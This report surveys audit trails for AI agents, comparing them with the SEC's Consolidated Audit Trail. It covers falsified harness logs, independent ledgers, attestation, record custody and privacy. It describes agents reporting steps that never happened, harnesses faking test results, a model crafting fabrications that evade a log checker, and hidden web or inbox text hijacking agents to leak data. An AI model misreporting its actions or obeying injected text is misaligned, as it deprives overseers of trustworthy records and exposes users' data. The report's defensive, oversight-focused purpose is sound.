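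Random checks are good at finding sloppy logging but poor at finding a few deliberate deletions. If Company B hid 100 of a million bookings, 300 checks would have about a 3% chance of finding one, and the auditor would need about 30,000 checks for a 95% chance. She would do better to check every booking that led to a complaint or went over its limit, and sample the rest at random.

### Who wrote the entry

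A log can be complete and unaltered and still be wrong. How much to trust an entry depends largely on who or what wrote it.

| Writer | What it can record | How an entry could be false |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | Its plan and its account of what it did | The model may describe a step that never happened |
| The harness, the software that runs the agent | The messages and tool calls it handles | A fault, or the operator, may make it drop or change entries |
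| The receiving service | The requests that arrived and what it did with them | The service may make mistakes or have its own reasons to mislead |

The service's records are usually the best evidence of what reached it, but they show little else. The payment service can confirm a charge of €620, but not that the traveler had set a limit of €400.

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether outsiders can check a log that only the harness writes. None of the 16 agent frameworks it examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. The researchers also made one coding harness falsify its log in 28 runs, leaving out one of the model's replies in half of them and adding a sentence the model never produced in the other half. All 28 logs passed the harness's own hash-chain check, because the entries were already false when they were written.

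Omissions also happen by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming tasks, accepts only one tool call at a time. If the model sends three, the harness rejects the reply, asks for a single call, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, 19 of 28 logs from unmodified SWE-agent runs lacked tool calls that the model had made, though nothing in those logs looked wrong.

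Careful reading did not reliably reveal whether a log had been altered, so it was a poor substitute for comparing the log with a second record. When Dai and colleagues altered one detail in each of 115 logs, one model flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered logs, but also 42% of the originals. Groups of three human readers, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the originals.

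The researchers got much better results from a separate ledger that the harness couldn't write to. The ledger recorded the messages between the harness and the model, the programs that ran, and the files that changed. A simple program then compared the ledger and the log in both directions and caught all 28 falsified logs. In a later test, whose rules the researchers fixed before any of the records existed, the program found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs.

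The comparison did less well in an earlier round, when it found 109 of 115 alterations but also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered logs. After the researchers added exceptions, it flagged only one unaltered log. They also gave a model the rules and asked it to write fabrications that the rules would miss. It succeeded 35 times by repeating a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the log. After a one-line fix, all 50 further attempts failed.

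Whether a second record can expose a false log entry depends on where that record is made. In another experiment, the researchers had a harness change a failed software test to a pass before the model saw the result. The record of messages contained the same false result as the log, so it could not expose the change. But the test program had returned a failure code, and the ledger's record of running programs exposed the change in all 11 runs where it happened. Similarly, a record of Agent B's messages could show that it had asked for the €396 room to be released, but only Hotel 2 could confirm the release.

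The ledger is still no use if the operator controls it and is willing to falsify it. To test a check against this, the researchers obtained the model provider's stored copies of 708 model calls, and every one matched the ledger exactly. A developer that keeps such copies could therefore independently confirm what a deployer's agent read and requested. The experiments covered only programming tasks of up to seven minutes, so the detection rates may not carry over to agents that book hotels or work for days.

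### What attested hardware adds

Some processors can run a program in a protected area that even the machine's owner shouldn't be able to tamper with. The chip computes a hash of the program and signs it with a key that the manufacturer controls. This process, called remote attestation, lets an outsider check that the machine is running a particular published version of the program.

Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest putting the gateway that handles an agent's tool calls inside such an area. At present, a verifier has to trust Company B not to have switched off the logging. With attestation, she could check that the gateway's code matches a version that records every call. They list this as future work and warn that an attacker might steal a signing key or bypass the protection.

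The gateway would also have to be Agent B's only connection to outside services. If the agent could contact Hotel 2 through another program, the attested log would be accurate but incomplete. Company B could reduce this risk by keeping the passwords and payment details inside the gateway. Attestation covers only the code, so if Hotel 3 sent the agent a false price, the gateway would still record it.

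### Six claims and the evidence they need

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao's October 2026 paper, examines the claims companies make about their agents. A claim can be checked only if it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and dates covered, the records and who writes them, and the rule for deciding whether the claim is true. "Our agent is safe" can't be checked because it specifies none of these. The paper applies this approach to six common claims.

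| Claim | Evidence needed | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The deployed agent is the one we documented | Versions of the model, tools and controls in each run's record match those in force | Whether the model's documentation covers the controls around it |
| Every external action is logged | The log matches, in both directions, an independent record that every such action must reach | Whether an action avoided every recorded route |
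| A person approves every external transmission | The server that issues permissions has one that a user approved, covering the details of each transmission and valid at the time | What the person understood, and who is legally responsible |
| The agent follows policy P | The policy text in force, applied to the records of actions and approvals | Compliance with rules that depend on meaning, such as not revealing anyone's identity |
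| Our logs are complete and tamper-proof | Signatures and hash chain checked against a checkpoint held elsewhere, plus an independent record to test completeness | Events that no second record covers |
| Our evaluation shows the agent catches excessive permissions | The exact version tested, results for each data source against a trivial method, and a repeatable run | Whether the result holds in a new deployment |

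For example, the law firm whose document agent could email any address claims that in March 2026, every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm had prior approval for that recipient and attachment. To check this, an auditor compares the logs from the agent, the mail gateway and the server that issues permissions.

For one email, all three agree. The server recorded a user's approval four seconds before delivery, and the recipient and the attachment's hash match. For a second email, the agent's log shows that a user clicked "confirm" in the chat window, but the server's log, which is complete for that period, contains no approval. That email alone disproves the claim for the whole month. For a third email, the server's log was lost in a storage migration, so the auditor can't reach a verdict. The agent may have had approval, so it would be a mistake to treat the lost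 record as a violation.

The gateway also recorded four emails with attachments from the agent's account, while the agent's signed log contains only three. Either the agent or a person using the same account could have sent the extra one, so this discrepancy also remains unresolved until another record shows who sent it.

A claim that every email an agent sent in March had approval is much easier to disprove than to support. Zhao gives a short proof that compares two possible cases with identical agent logs. In the first, every email had approval. In the second, the agent also sent an unapproved email and left it out of its log. An auditor who reads only that log must reach the same verdict in both cases, so she can never safely conclude that the claim is true. Hash chains, signatures and checkpoints don't change this, because they cover the same entries in both cases.

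The proof works only if the independent records are accurate and the people running the agent can't alter them. In the example, the law firm's own IT department supplies the gateway log and its identity team supplies the permissions log. These logs may satisfy the firm's managers, but a client suing the firm would want at least one record from outside it, such as a log from the recipient's mail server.

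The records in the example are invented, and the paper reports no test of the method. Its only result comes from rerunning the team's own benchmark, which scores tools for spotting agents with more permissions than they need. One set of rules scored 0.654 overall on a scale from 0 to 1, but between 0.411 and 0.961 on individual data sources. Flagging every agent scored 0.601. The variation is a warning about the sixth claim, since a company could quote whichever figure sounded best. The result is no evidence that auditors would reach the right verdicts with the method. Zhao proposes a test of this, in which researchers would plant known violations, delete some of the records and count the correct verdicts. The experiments with falsified harness logs already cover part of that test.

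### Blocking work that arrives without evidence

*Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026), also from October, takes a more practical approach. Kainan and Hershman work for JFrog, which sells tools for managing software releases, and they focus mainly on code written by agents. A code repository shows what changed but not which agent sessions produced the change, what tools they used or whether a person reviewed them.

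One proposal is a signed statement for each finished piece of work, such as a set of code changes. The statement records the agent software, the person accountable, the final result and the hash of each session's log. The logs and the signing key are kept where the agent's tools can't reach them. Before the code goes into use, an automated gate checks the signature and the hashes, and blocks the release if the statement is missing or a log doesn't match its hash.

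An auditor can use Zhao's method to determine what she can conclude when a record is missing. The gate gives the company a reason to keep its records. On GitHub, a popular site for hosting code, a required check that reports "skipped" counts as passed, so the evidence check has to be set to fail, rather than skip, when a record is missing.

A gate works well for software because software has a natural pause before release. Agent B had no such pause, and a statement signed after the booking would have come too late to stop the €620 payment. The payment service could instead refuse large payments without a signed record of the customer's limit. That would catch the overspending before the payment went through, if the limit had reached Company B intact.

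Kainan and Hershman describe the parts of their system but report no results from using it. They acknowledge that a valid signature doesn't show that the statement is complete or true. Suppose an agent writes a change in two sessions and the logging software captures only one. The statement lists one log, the signature and the hash are both valid, and the gate lets the code through. A record from the company that supplied the model could reveal the missing session, but the gate doesn't require one.

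## Who holds the records and who may read them

An investigator who wants to compare Company B's log with a hotel's or a model supplier's has to obtain both. Who keeps the records determines how long that takes and whether Company B finds out first. Securities regulators use three arrangements: a central database, records that firms send in when asked, and records that trading venues keep ready for the authorities.

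### Three ways to hold trading records

Better Markets' *Comment Letter SEC Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026) describes a case that shows how the three differ. According to the SEC's charges, Lawrence Billimek, who worked for a large asset manager, told Alan Williams about the firm's market-moving trades before they happened. Williams traded the same securities the same day, and the scheme made at least $47 million.

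With the CAT, an investigator can look for such a scheme without asking anyone. She starts with the asset manager's orders and searches for accounts, at any broker, that kept buying just before them. The raw data reach her by the second morning. Because the SEC removed names from the CAT, she must ask the broker who is behind a suspicious account. Nobody outside the regulators and the CAT's operator learns of her interest until she does.

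With electronic blue sheets (EBS), she must decide which brokers to ask and what to ask about. They generally have ten business days to respond. If Williams's broker isn't on her list, she learns nothing about him. Every broker she asks finds out which stock she is looking at, and an indiscreet employee could warn the customer.

In the European Union, firms report completed trades, including the customer's identity, to a national authority by the end of the next working day, but trading venues keep the order records. An investigator can therefore find Williams's purchases quickly, but has to ask each venue for orders placed around the same time. If the venue is abroad, the request normally goes through that country's authority. The venue learns of the request, but the trader and his broker don't have to be told.

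| Arrangement | What she can search at once | What she must ask for | Who learns of the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central database (CAT) | Orders and trades across all markets, under customer codes | The customer's name | The broker, once she asks for the name |
| Held by firms (EBS) | Nothing | Trades and names, broker by broker | Every broker she asks |
| Held by venues (EU) | Completed trades, with the customer's identity | Orders, venue by venue | Every venue she asks |

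The CAT is less centralized in practice than the table suggests. SIFMA's *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT* states that, as the group understands it, regulators can download large parts of the database into their own systems. SIFMA objects that each copy is another place where a breach could occur. The copies also make it harder to supervise how officials use the data, because the CAT's access log can record a download but not later searches of the downloaded file. SIFMA wants regulators to work inside a secure shared workspace instead.

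It also wants the SEC to replace EBS for stocks and options with a simpler system, in which regulators find suspicious trading in the CAT and then ask the broker only who the account holder is. SIFMA first proposed this almost ten years ago. The new system would save brokers from supplying the same trades twice and would keep names with the firms that already have them.

### Who owns and runs the CAT

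The SROs jointly own the CAT through a company that pays a FINRA subsidiary to run the database. Most of the SROs are exchanges, and the largest exchange groups are for-profit companies that compete with each other and with the brokers whose orders they can look up.

FINRA (2026) describes the voting rules in a letter to the SEC. As of June 2026, 28 SROs had one vote each, and important decisions, such as changes to the plan or its fees, needed 19 votes. A company that owns several exchanges gets a vote for each. By the SEC's list, Cboe and Nasdaq have six exchanges each, the New York Stock Exchange's group has five and MIAX has four, so these four groups have 21 votes and can pass any decision they agree on. Ten votes are enough to block an important decision, and Cboe and Nasdaq together have 12. FINRA, which oversees the more than 40% of stock trading that happens away from exchanges,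 has one vote.

The SEC has no vote, although it is one of the CAT's main users and wrote the rule behind it. FINRA argues that much of the system's cost and complexity comes from choices in that rule and from later interpretations by the SEC and its staff. Brokers have no vote either. In 2023 the SEC approved a funding model that a court later threw out. SIFMA complained at the time of the approval that brokers would pay more than 80% of the costs under the model (quoted in CFO Brew's *SEC approves new funding proposal for the Consolidated Audit Trail*, 2023).

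The SEC could therefore ask for features without paying for them, and the exchanges could approve budgets that brokers mostly paid for, so neither had much reason to limit spending. FINRA had warned the SEC against this kind of joint plan before the SEC adopted the rule in 2012.

### The proposal to give the CAT to the SEC

In August 2026, SEC chairman Paul Atkins told the self-regulatory organizations that he had asked his staff to draft a replacement for this structure (Atkins, 2026, *SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should be Made to CAT*). The SEC issued the proposal on November 20, and the Federal Register published it on November 24 as *Restructuring the Governance and Funding Model of the Consolidated Audit Trail*.

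The proposal would rescind Rule 613, which makes the SROs run the CAT together. Under a new Rule 17a-26, exchanges and brokers would report to the SEC or an organization it designates, and the SEC would own the system. Congress would fund it through the SEC's budget. Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026) summarizes the SEC's reasoning that disputes over funding and priorities persist because those who pay for the system have never fully controlled it. Comments are due by January 25, 2027. Atkins expected the whole transition to last until late 2027 and gave instructions to keep the existing infrastructure and reporting formats.

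The industry mostly supports the idea. FINRA recommended nearly the same arrangement in June, arguing that the SEC is a single, non-commercial body with authority over everyone who reports. It asked that SROs keep their access to the data and be reimbursed for what they spent building the system, including their loans to it. SIFMA also wants the SEC to take charge of the system and fund it, with a broader advisory committee that would include retail brokers and security experts. According to Legis1, SIFMA suggested that FINRA's subsidiary could keep operating the database.

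Nasdaq, Cboe and the trading firm Citadel all supported funding the CAT through Congress, according to Legis1, and the two exchange groups asked that all SROs have equal access to the data. That request makes sense if a FINRA subsidiary stays on as the operator, because exchanges police their own markets and wouldn't want to depend on a fellow SRO for evidence. They all have a financial interest in the change, since they or their members now pay for the CAT. FINRA's version would also draw on Section 31 fees, which the SEC charges on securities sales, so the industry and its customers might still pay through those fees.

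The American Securities Association, a trade group that has led the opposition to the CAT's data collection, welcomed the proposal too. *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (Randall, 2026) quotes the group's president calling the CAT "a honeypot of sensitive investor information" that exposed Americans to warrantless surveillance and foreign hackers. Government ownership of the database seems unlikely to ease concerns about government surveillance. Removing names from the system probably did more to address them than the change of owner will.

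Better Markets, which supports the CAT, wants the SEC to secure funding for the system before taking control of it, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog urges SEC to secure funding before taking control of trade-tracking system* (2026). This concern is serious because Congress sets the SEC's budget every year, and lawmakers who disliked the CAT could underfund it without voting to abolish it. An industry-funded system also has funding problems, but it doesn't depend on an annual vote.

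### What officials may do with the data

Rule 613 lets the SROs use CAT data only for surveillance and other regulatory purposes. An exchange may make commercial use only of data it reported itself. Without this limit, an exchange's sales staff could look up which brokers send their orders to a rival and offer them a better deal. The rule also requires a barrier between an exchange's regulatory staff and the rest of the company, and a record of each time someone accesses the data. The SEC proposes to rescind Rule 613, so the new system will need its own limits, which should also bind the SEC.

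Private litigants can't search the CAT, so an investor who sues her broker has to obtain the broker's own records through the court. Brokers have no access either, and SIFMA objected in 2023 that the industry could not even review the CAT data that the SEC used in its regulatory initiatives. The secrecy protects other firms' trading strategies, but it also prevents people affected by a decision from checking the evidence for it.

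In its April 2026 concept release, the SEC listed civil liberties among its reasons for considering changes. An official could, for example, use the database to target a particular person, such as a political opponent or a former spouse. A rule limiting the purpose of searches doesn't physically prevent such a search, and the official can always claim it was for surveillance. The access log helps against this misuse only if someone other than the official reads it.

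Reading a random sample of the log would catch few improper searches. Suppose an official makes 2,000 searches a year, four of them improper, and a reviewer checks 5% of the searches at random. She has about a 19% chance of seeing any of the four (1 − 0.95^4). It would be more effective to require a case number for every search, and a colleague's approval for any search that starts from one person instead of a pattern of trading. The reviewer could then concentrate on searches about individuals and compare them with the case files.

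If an agency had to publish each year how many searches it made, how many concerned a single person and how many of those led to a case, outsiders could notice if searches about individuals jumped from 300 to 9,000. They still couldn't tell whether any particular search was justified. The figures would have to be fairly broad, since an entry as detailed as "one search, about one trader, in one small company's shares" might tip off a suspect.

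### Where agent records should stay

The sources on the CAT don't discuss AI agents, so applying its custody arrangements to agents is an inference. A central database of agent activity is the easiest of the three to reject for general use. It would gather in one place what millions of people asked their assistants to buy, write and look up, and government officials would likely be among its readers. Those requests reveal far more about people than trading orders do.

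Leaving the records with the companies that make them avoids this and requires no transfer, but it slows investigations. Suppose the traveler complains about the €620 charge for her hotel in Vienna, and an investigator starts with the payment service. Its record points to Company B, whose record points to Company A. If each company takes ten business days to answer, and the investigator can't identify the next one until the last has replied, collecting the three logs takes six weeks. With a longer chain of agents, it might take months.

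Part of the remedy is to require companies to preserve records before they have to hand them over. A company that receives a preservation notice could be required to stop deleting the relevant records immediately and pass the notice, with the trace identifier, to the companies before and after it in the chain. Software could do this within minutes. The investigator would still wait for the contents, but the records would not be deleted in the meantime. Once each company confirmed receipt, she would know whom to ask and could send all her requests on the same day. Ten business days is too long when harm is ongoing, so a rule could set a deadline of a day or two for those cases.

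A request also gives a company the chance to alter old entries, prepare a convenient explanation, or warn a customer who is the real suspect. Outside checkpoints make only the first of these hard to do without detection. The European arrangement helps here because the investigator can first go to the payment service and the hotels, which correspond roughly to trading venues, and get a good idea of what Agent B did before she contacts Company B. If she must approach the company early, she may need the power to forbid it temporarily from telling the suspect.

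Services can't replace the deployer as record keeper. A small hotel may store only its bookings, not the holds that Agent B released, and no hotel knows what the traveler asked for. The choice between the arrangements therefore depends partly on which record she needs.

A developer could also hold the records for all the deployers that use its model, since it already sees much of the traffic. That would be convenient for investigators, but it would repeat the exchanges' conflict of interest. A developer with Company B's complete logs would know which hotels pay well and which customers spend most, and could use this to launch its own travel agent. The developer may also have caused the problem under investigation. If developers keep such records, they need the limits that Rule 613 puts on exchanges, with no commercial use of other companies' data and a barrier between the people who handle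 investigations and the people who build products.

### Different readers for agent records

Securities law limits the CAT to a short list of readers because the CAT exists for regulators. Agent records have more potential readers, and hardly any of them need the whole log.

| Reader | What the reader needs | What the reader should not see |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Records from every company in a case, with names where the case requires them | Tasks of customers unconnected with the case |
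| Incident investigator | Everything about one incident, including settings, tool results and any reasoning trace | Records of other tasks, unless they show the same fault |
| Accredited auditor | A sample of records, the checkpoints, and the versions of prompts and tools in force | Names and message contents that the check doesn't require |
| Affected person | What the agent did for her or to her, in plain language | Other people's data, or rules that would help someone evade fraud checks |
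| Researcher | Many records without names, in a workspace that blocks downloads | Anything that identifies a person |
| Public | Totals of incidents, refusals and official requests for records | Individual records |

The regulator and the incident investigator have separate rows because one can punish a company and the other tries to find out what went wrong. In American aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents, while a different agency can fine an airline. A company will probably be more forthcoming about its agent's mistakes if the investigator can't fine it. But a company shouldn't be able to shield a record from a regulator by giving it to an investigator first, so the regulator should still be able to request the original from the company.

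The CAT is a poor model for the affected person's access to records, because an investor who can't search it still gets trade confirmations from her broker, while the traveler may have only a card statement and the words "Room booked". The traveler should be able to get the full history of her task without suing, including the €396 room that Agent B gave up. If a regulator or court relies on other companies' records, anyone disadvantaged by the decision should also be able to see the relevant records, in confidence if necessary.

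The traveler should request her records through Company A, which has her account and can verify her identity. Company B knows her only by a code, and someone else who learned the code could ask for her travel plans. If Agent B paid for three travelers' rooms at once, as in the €1,260 group booking, she should see the total and her own €420 but not the other two names.

Some affected people never used the agent. A job applicant rejected by an employer's agent has no account with anyone in the chain. She may not know that an agent was involved, so a right to see the records would be useless to her unless someone is also required to tell her about the agent. Hotel 2 is in a similar position if it wants to know why an agent keeps booking its rooms and releasing them, although it can at least check its own log.

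An auditor needs less access than an investigator, but she may not look very hard if Company B chooses and pays her. Instead, a regulator or a large customer such as Company A could pick the auditor from an accredited list and send Company B the bill. The auditor should also draw the sample herself, as in any check for missing records.

Researchers could use the kind of workspace that SIFMA wants for regulators, where they can analyze the data but not export it. They might study, for instance, how often agents exceed a spending limit after a failed payment. Removing names isn't enough to protect people's privacy, because a record of a flight, a clinic and a hotel on particular dates could identify a person to anyone who knows her.

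### Requests or continuous reporting

Sharing records only on request works when there is a complaint or an obvious accident, but it works badly when nobody has noticed a problem. In the Billimek case, the asset manager's clients had no way of knowing that someone was trading ahead of them, and blue sheets would have helped only an investigator who already suspected it.

An agent could cause harm that no single business would notice. If Agent B placed holds on thousands of hotel rooms and released nearly all of them, each hotel would see only a few canceled reservations. A regulator who continuously received records of every hold would notice the pattern within days. She would also receive the travel plans of everyone who had used the agent, though nearly all of them had done nothing relevant to her work.

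Regular reports of totals are a possible compromise. Suppose Company B reports each month how many actions of each type its agents took, and how many they reversed. A report of 90,000 room holds and 2,000 bookings would mean the agents had released about 98% of the rooms, and the regulator could then request the detailed records. The report would contain no traveler's name or destination. A company might misstate its totals, so the regulator should occasionally compare them with figures from a few large services.

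Totals would miss an individual traveler's extra €220 among thousands of bookings, as well as types of harm that nobody thought to count. In these cases, complaints have to start the process, which is another reason to give affected people access to their own records.

Continuous detailed reporting is easier to defend for a narrow class of agents, such as those that move large sums or could disrupt a shared system within minutes. These agents can cause harm quickly and across company boundaries, and their records would mostly contain amounts and targets. Even so, only one regulator should receive the data, for one stated purpose. A database of agent records that several agencies could search would be hard to limit to its original purpose and even harder to dismantle.

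### Custodians where no regulator has authority

Nearly everything above assumes that some authority can demand the records, but in many cases none can. Company B might be in a country whose regulators have no power over hotel agents or no interest in a foreign traveler's complaint. That leaves a choice among several private custodians, none of them neutral.

The simplest arrangement is a contract. Company A could refuse to delegate tasks to Company B unless Company B deposits its encrypted records with an independent firm and agrees on when the firm will release them. This gives Company A some protection, but the traveler isn't a party to the agreement, so the contract should also let customers trigger a release. Otherwise the two companies could settle their differences without her.

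Card networks have more leverage than a foreign regulator because they can cut off a company that doesn't comply. They already bind banks and merchants in most countries by contract, and they have procedures for disputed charges. A network could require a company that lets an agent pay by card to produce the customer's instruction and spending limit when she disputes a payment, and could refund her if the company fails to. This requirement would not cover actions that don't involve a card payment, such as deleting files or sending a defamatory email.

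Insurers could make record-keeping a condition of cover and read the records when someone files a claim. They can afford good investigators, but they save money when they find that a policy doesn't apply, so an insurer shouldn't hold the only copy.

Agent companies could instead set up a joint body, as the exchanges did for the CAT under the SEC's orders. The CAT's history suggests that each corporate group should get one vote, rather than each product or license. Under that rule, the CAT would have had at most 11 votes in June instead of 28, and the four big exchange groups would have held four of them instead of 21. The customers and services that depend on the records should also have votes. Anyone who can demand a new field in the records should pay at least part of the cost of collecting it.

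Such a body would be weaker than the CAT in one way, because an agent company that disliked the rules could resign, whereas an exchange can't leave the CAT and stay in business. Membership would have to offer some benefit, perhaps better terms from card networks, insurers or large services.

A person who runs an agent on her own computer is unlikely to join a record-keeping scheme or pay for a custodian. She could keep her own log, but it would carry little weight in a dispute over what she had told the agent to do. The main evidence would be the records of the services the agent used. A service in the same country as the person harmed is also the party a local court can most easily reach. If an Austrian hotel overcharged a guest through a foreign agent, an Austrian court could order the hotel to produce its records even if it could not compel the agent's operator to do so.

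## Protecting personal data and securing the stored records

Whoever keeps activity records also has to protect the people whose data they contain. The 2016 plan for the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), which tracks orders in US securities markets, would have stored investors' tax numbers. The CAT now uses a code instead, and it has also dropped names and addresses. Agents' logs hold much more information about people than securities orders do, so they need more protection than a code provides.

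### How a tax number becomes a code

American investors give their brokers a nine-digit tax number, usually a Social Security number. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System* (2026) describes how this number is converted into a CAT Customer ID (CCID). The broker runs the tax number through a formula and reports only the result, called a Transformed Identifier (TID), to a database isolated from all other customer information. Software there transforms the TID again to produce the CCID, which the broker never learns. Only the CCID is added to the trading data.

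A customer with accounts at Broker X and Broker Y gets the same TID from both, and therefore the same CCID. A regulator can follow her trading across brokers without seeing her name or tax number.

The broker's formula alone would protect almost nobody. According to the Financial Information Forum, it is SHA-256, a standard public hash. A thief can't reverse the hash, but could hash all one billion possible nine-digit numbers and look for a match. A laptop that computes a million hashes a second would finish in 17 minutes, and a good graphics card in under a second. The full table of numbers and hashes would take up about 36 gigabytes. A longer hash wouldn't help, because there would still be only a billion numbers to try.

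The second transformation helps only if outsiders can't repeat it, for example because it uses a secret key. But the isolated database keeps the TIDs, and the Forum wanted the operator to delete each one after creating the CCID. The SROs replied that the software would then give returning customers a new code every time. The SEC agreed and added that only a few approved staff can get temporary access to the database.

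As a possible compromise, the software could hash each TID again with a secret key kept on separate hardware, and store only the result. It would still recognize returning customers, but a thief who copied the database without the key couldn't test the billion numbers.

Regulators can identify the customer behind a CCID more easily than thieves can. A regulator who already has someone's tax number can enter it in the query tool to get that person's CCID. To go from a CCID to a name, the regulator finds the account codes that brokers have reported for that customer and asks one of the brokers for the name. FindKnowDo's *SEC Approves CAT NMS Plan Amendments to Reduce Costs* describes a new table that will link CCIDs to account codes for regulators.

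The system works less well for foreign investors. An investor who showed Broker X a passport and Broker Y a national identity card would have two TIDs and two CCIDs. If she then sold shares to herself to create a false impression of demand, the trade would appear to be between two different people. The SEC admits that this could hide the full extent of a person's trading, and that a regulator couldn't use one CCID to find the others. Brokers have instructions on which document to use, and a marker identifies foreign customers' trades, but a regulator may still have to ask several brokers.

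### How names left the CAT

The SEC removed personal data in three steps.

| Date | What brokers could stop reporting | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | Individuals' tax numbers, full birth dates and account numbers | Names, addresses and birth years |
| February 2025 | Names, addresses and birth years of people with US tax numbers | The same details for foreigners, and the names and addresses of companies |
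| January 2026 | Names, addresses and birth years of all other customers, and companies' tax numbers | Codes, the type of customer, and public identifiers for some companies |

The 2025 step left the choice to brokers, and some stopped updating their customers' details. Regulators then couldn't tell whether an old address was still correct. They had to ask brokers for data that the CAT nominally still held, while the SROs paid to maintain the software for it. The 2026 order removes the fields. The SROs expect this to save $7 million to $9 million a year, after a one-time cost of about $5 million.

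One reason for dropping companies' tax numbers from the CAT was that a broker could enter a person's Social Security number by mistake. Both numbers have nine digits, and the companies' numbers went into the CAT unencrypted. Agent logs will have this problem on a much larger scale, because a free-text field can contain anything.

Removing old data takes longer than changing the rule. Under the SROs' provisional timetable, regulators would stop seeing names about three months after the amendment took effect, and the system would start rejecting new names some months later. Deletion would follow about 9 to 12 months after the operator had completed and verified a data migration, and would itself take two or three months. The final wording also lets the operator make the data "inaccessible to regulatory users" instead of deleting them. That would satisfy people worried about official snooping,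 but it wouldn't protect the data from hackers, so a similar rule for agents should require deletion.

### The Fourth Amendment argument

The American Securities Association told the SEC that the CAT's collection of personal data violated the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. In April 2024, two investors, Erik Davidson and John Restivo, and a conservative think tank sued the SEC in a federal court in Texas, claiming that the whole database violates the amendment. Their *Class-Action Complaint for Declaratory, Injunctive, and Mandamus Relief* (2024) calls the CAT one of the greatest mandatory collections of personal financial data in American history. They also argue that the SEC had no authority from Congress to create it.

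Their lawyers work for the New Civil Liberties Alliance (NCLA), a nonprofit. NCLA (2026) emphasizes that the CAT records every investor's trades, even when no one suspects them of wrongdoing. An investigator normally needs a reason to look at someone's affairs, but the CAT collects the data in advance, in case a reason arises.

The SEC moved to dismiss the case in July 2024. A year later, it asked for a pause, saying its own review might resolve some of the complaints, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Seeks to Pause Market Surveillance Case During Review* (2025). One option in that review was to stop collecting personal data. Katten's *Texas Court Stays CAT Class Action, But Reporting Must Continue* reports that the judge paused the case until January 15, 2026. The plaintiffs opposed a further delay that month, and NCLA has since complained that the SEC kept the case from judicial review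 for more than two years.

Outside court, the SEC replies that it takes the concern seriously, has removed the requirement to collect personal data, and limits and logs access to the CAT. The New York Stock Exchange went further and told the SEC that CCIDs pose "no cybersecurity or privacy risk". That claim is too strong, because TIDs are stored and people can be looked up by tax number. SIFMA also warned that once a regulator has linked a code to a person for one investigation, she can keep following that person's trades across all brokers indefinitely, even without evidence of wrongdoing.

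The legal outcome is hard to predict. In 1976 the Supreme Court held that bank customers had no reasonable expectation of privacy in records held by their banks, which helps the government. In June 2026 the Court ruled the other way on location data. According to NACDL (2026), an association of criminal defense lawyers, it held that people keep a reasonable expectation of privacy in such data even when a company stores them. The Court didn't decide whether the police warrant in that case was valid.

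Applying the 2026 ruling to trading records is an inference, and a court could easily decide that the ruling doesn't cover them. The argument seems stronger when applied to a government database of agents' activity, because an agent's log can contain a person's movements, messages and searches. The SEC's November 2026 proposal would rescind the rule the plaintiffs are challenging, but the collection would continue under a new one, so the constitutional question would remain.

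SIFMA's objection suggests that the codes in agent records should be designed differently from those in the CAT. The CAT needs a lasting code for each customer because the customer may be breaking the law. In an agent's records, the agent or the company behind it is more often under suspicion. The agent could therefore have a lasting identifier while its user gets a new code for each task, and only Company A could link those codes.

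### More requests through an older system

Taking names out of the CAT has increased the use of electronic blue sheets, which exchanges went back to using for customer data after the February 2025 exemption. Regulators can also no longer search the CAT by name, which is a problem when a tip gives only a name and a city, such as "John Smith of Denver". In the SEC staff's experience, asking a broker can take materially longer than looking up a name, but the delay rarely hinders an investigation. Better Markets, however, argued that the change would make it harder to catch manipulators.

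EBS is also less secure in some respects than the CAT, the system it is replacing. The Financial Information Forum told the SEC that a single EBS response could contain tens or hundreds of thousands of unencrypted Social Security numbers. The forum knew of no rule requiring regulators to encrypt them in storage. EBS files also attach each number to specific trades, which the CAT never did.

The change probably still makes the worst possible breach less severe. A thief who broke into the old CAT could have taken details of nearly every American investor, but a stolen blue-sheet file exposes only the customers in that request. This advantage shrinks as regulators send more requests and keep the files. The Forum has suggested deleting customer data when the investigation ends. The same condition should apply to agents' logs, since a company cannot protect the copies that investigators hold.

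### A security proposal that went nowhere

The SEC had already tried to deal with copies in August 2020, when it proposed requiring SROs to analyze CAT data inside secure workspaces set up by the CAT's operator, with exceptions for those that could show equivalent security elsewhere. The proposal would have limited downloads from the main search tool to 200,000 records per query. It also included a common security program and a working group of the SROs' security officers.

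The SEC appears never to have adopted it. In April 2026 the SEC was still asking whether SROs should follow uniform security policies and whether the CAT needed further controls on downloaded data. It also asked about "zero trust", the practice of checking every request because an attacker may already be inside the network.

Even a careful regulator can lose data. In 2017 the SEC disclosed that hackers had broken into EDGAR, its system for company filings, and might have traded on what they found.

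Zero trust suits agents because the agent itself may be the attacker. If hidden text on a web page hijacks a travel-booking agent that can read its own log, the agent can send thousands of customers' travel plans to a stranger. The agent's software should therefore be able to add entries but not read old ones. Encryption can enforce this if the software encrypts each entry with a public key and the private key needed to decrypt it stays on another machine.

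### What an agent's log gives away

Suppose the traveler asks Agent A to get her travel dates from her mailbox. The agent opens an email from her brother about her appointment at a Vienna clinic and a colleague's message about his divorce. Neither man knows about the log or has consented to it.

Passwords can end up in logs too. In 2019 Facebook disclosed that it had stored hundreds of millions of users' passwords in readable form on its internal systems. Ireland's data protection regulator later fined Facebook's owner, Meta, €91 million. This mistake is easier to make with an agent, because users may type a password into the conversation.

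Logs also help attackers directly. If hidden text persuaded Agent B to release its rooms, the log would contain the exact words that worked. Surapani and colleagues point out that an inbox is both something an agent acts on and a source of hostile instructions. If an investigator asks an AI model to summarize a log containing a copy of that inbox, the same instructions could hijack her model, so she should give it no tools and no access to other cases.

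Ezell and colleagues recommend sharing redacted logs in incident reports, with codes in place of users' names, and keeping the full logs for investigators. That is sensible for publication, but the company still has to decide how to store the full logs, which are the most sensitive copy.

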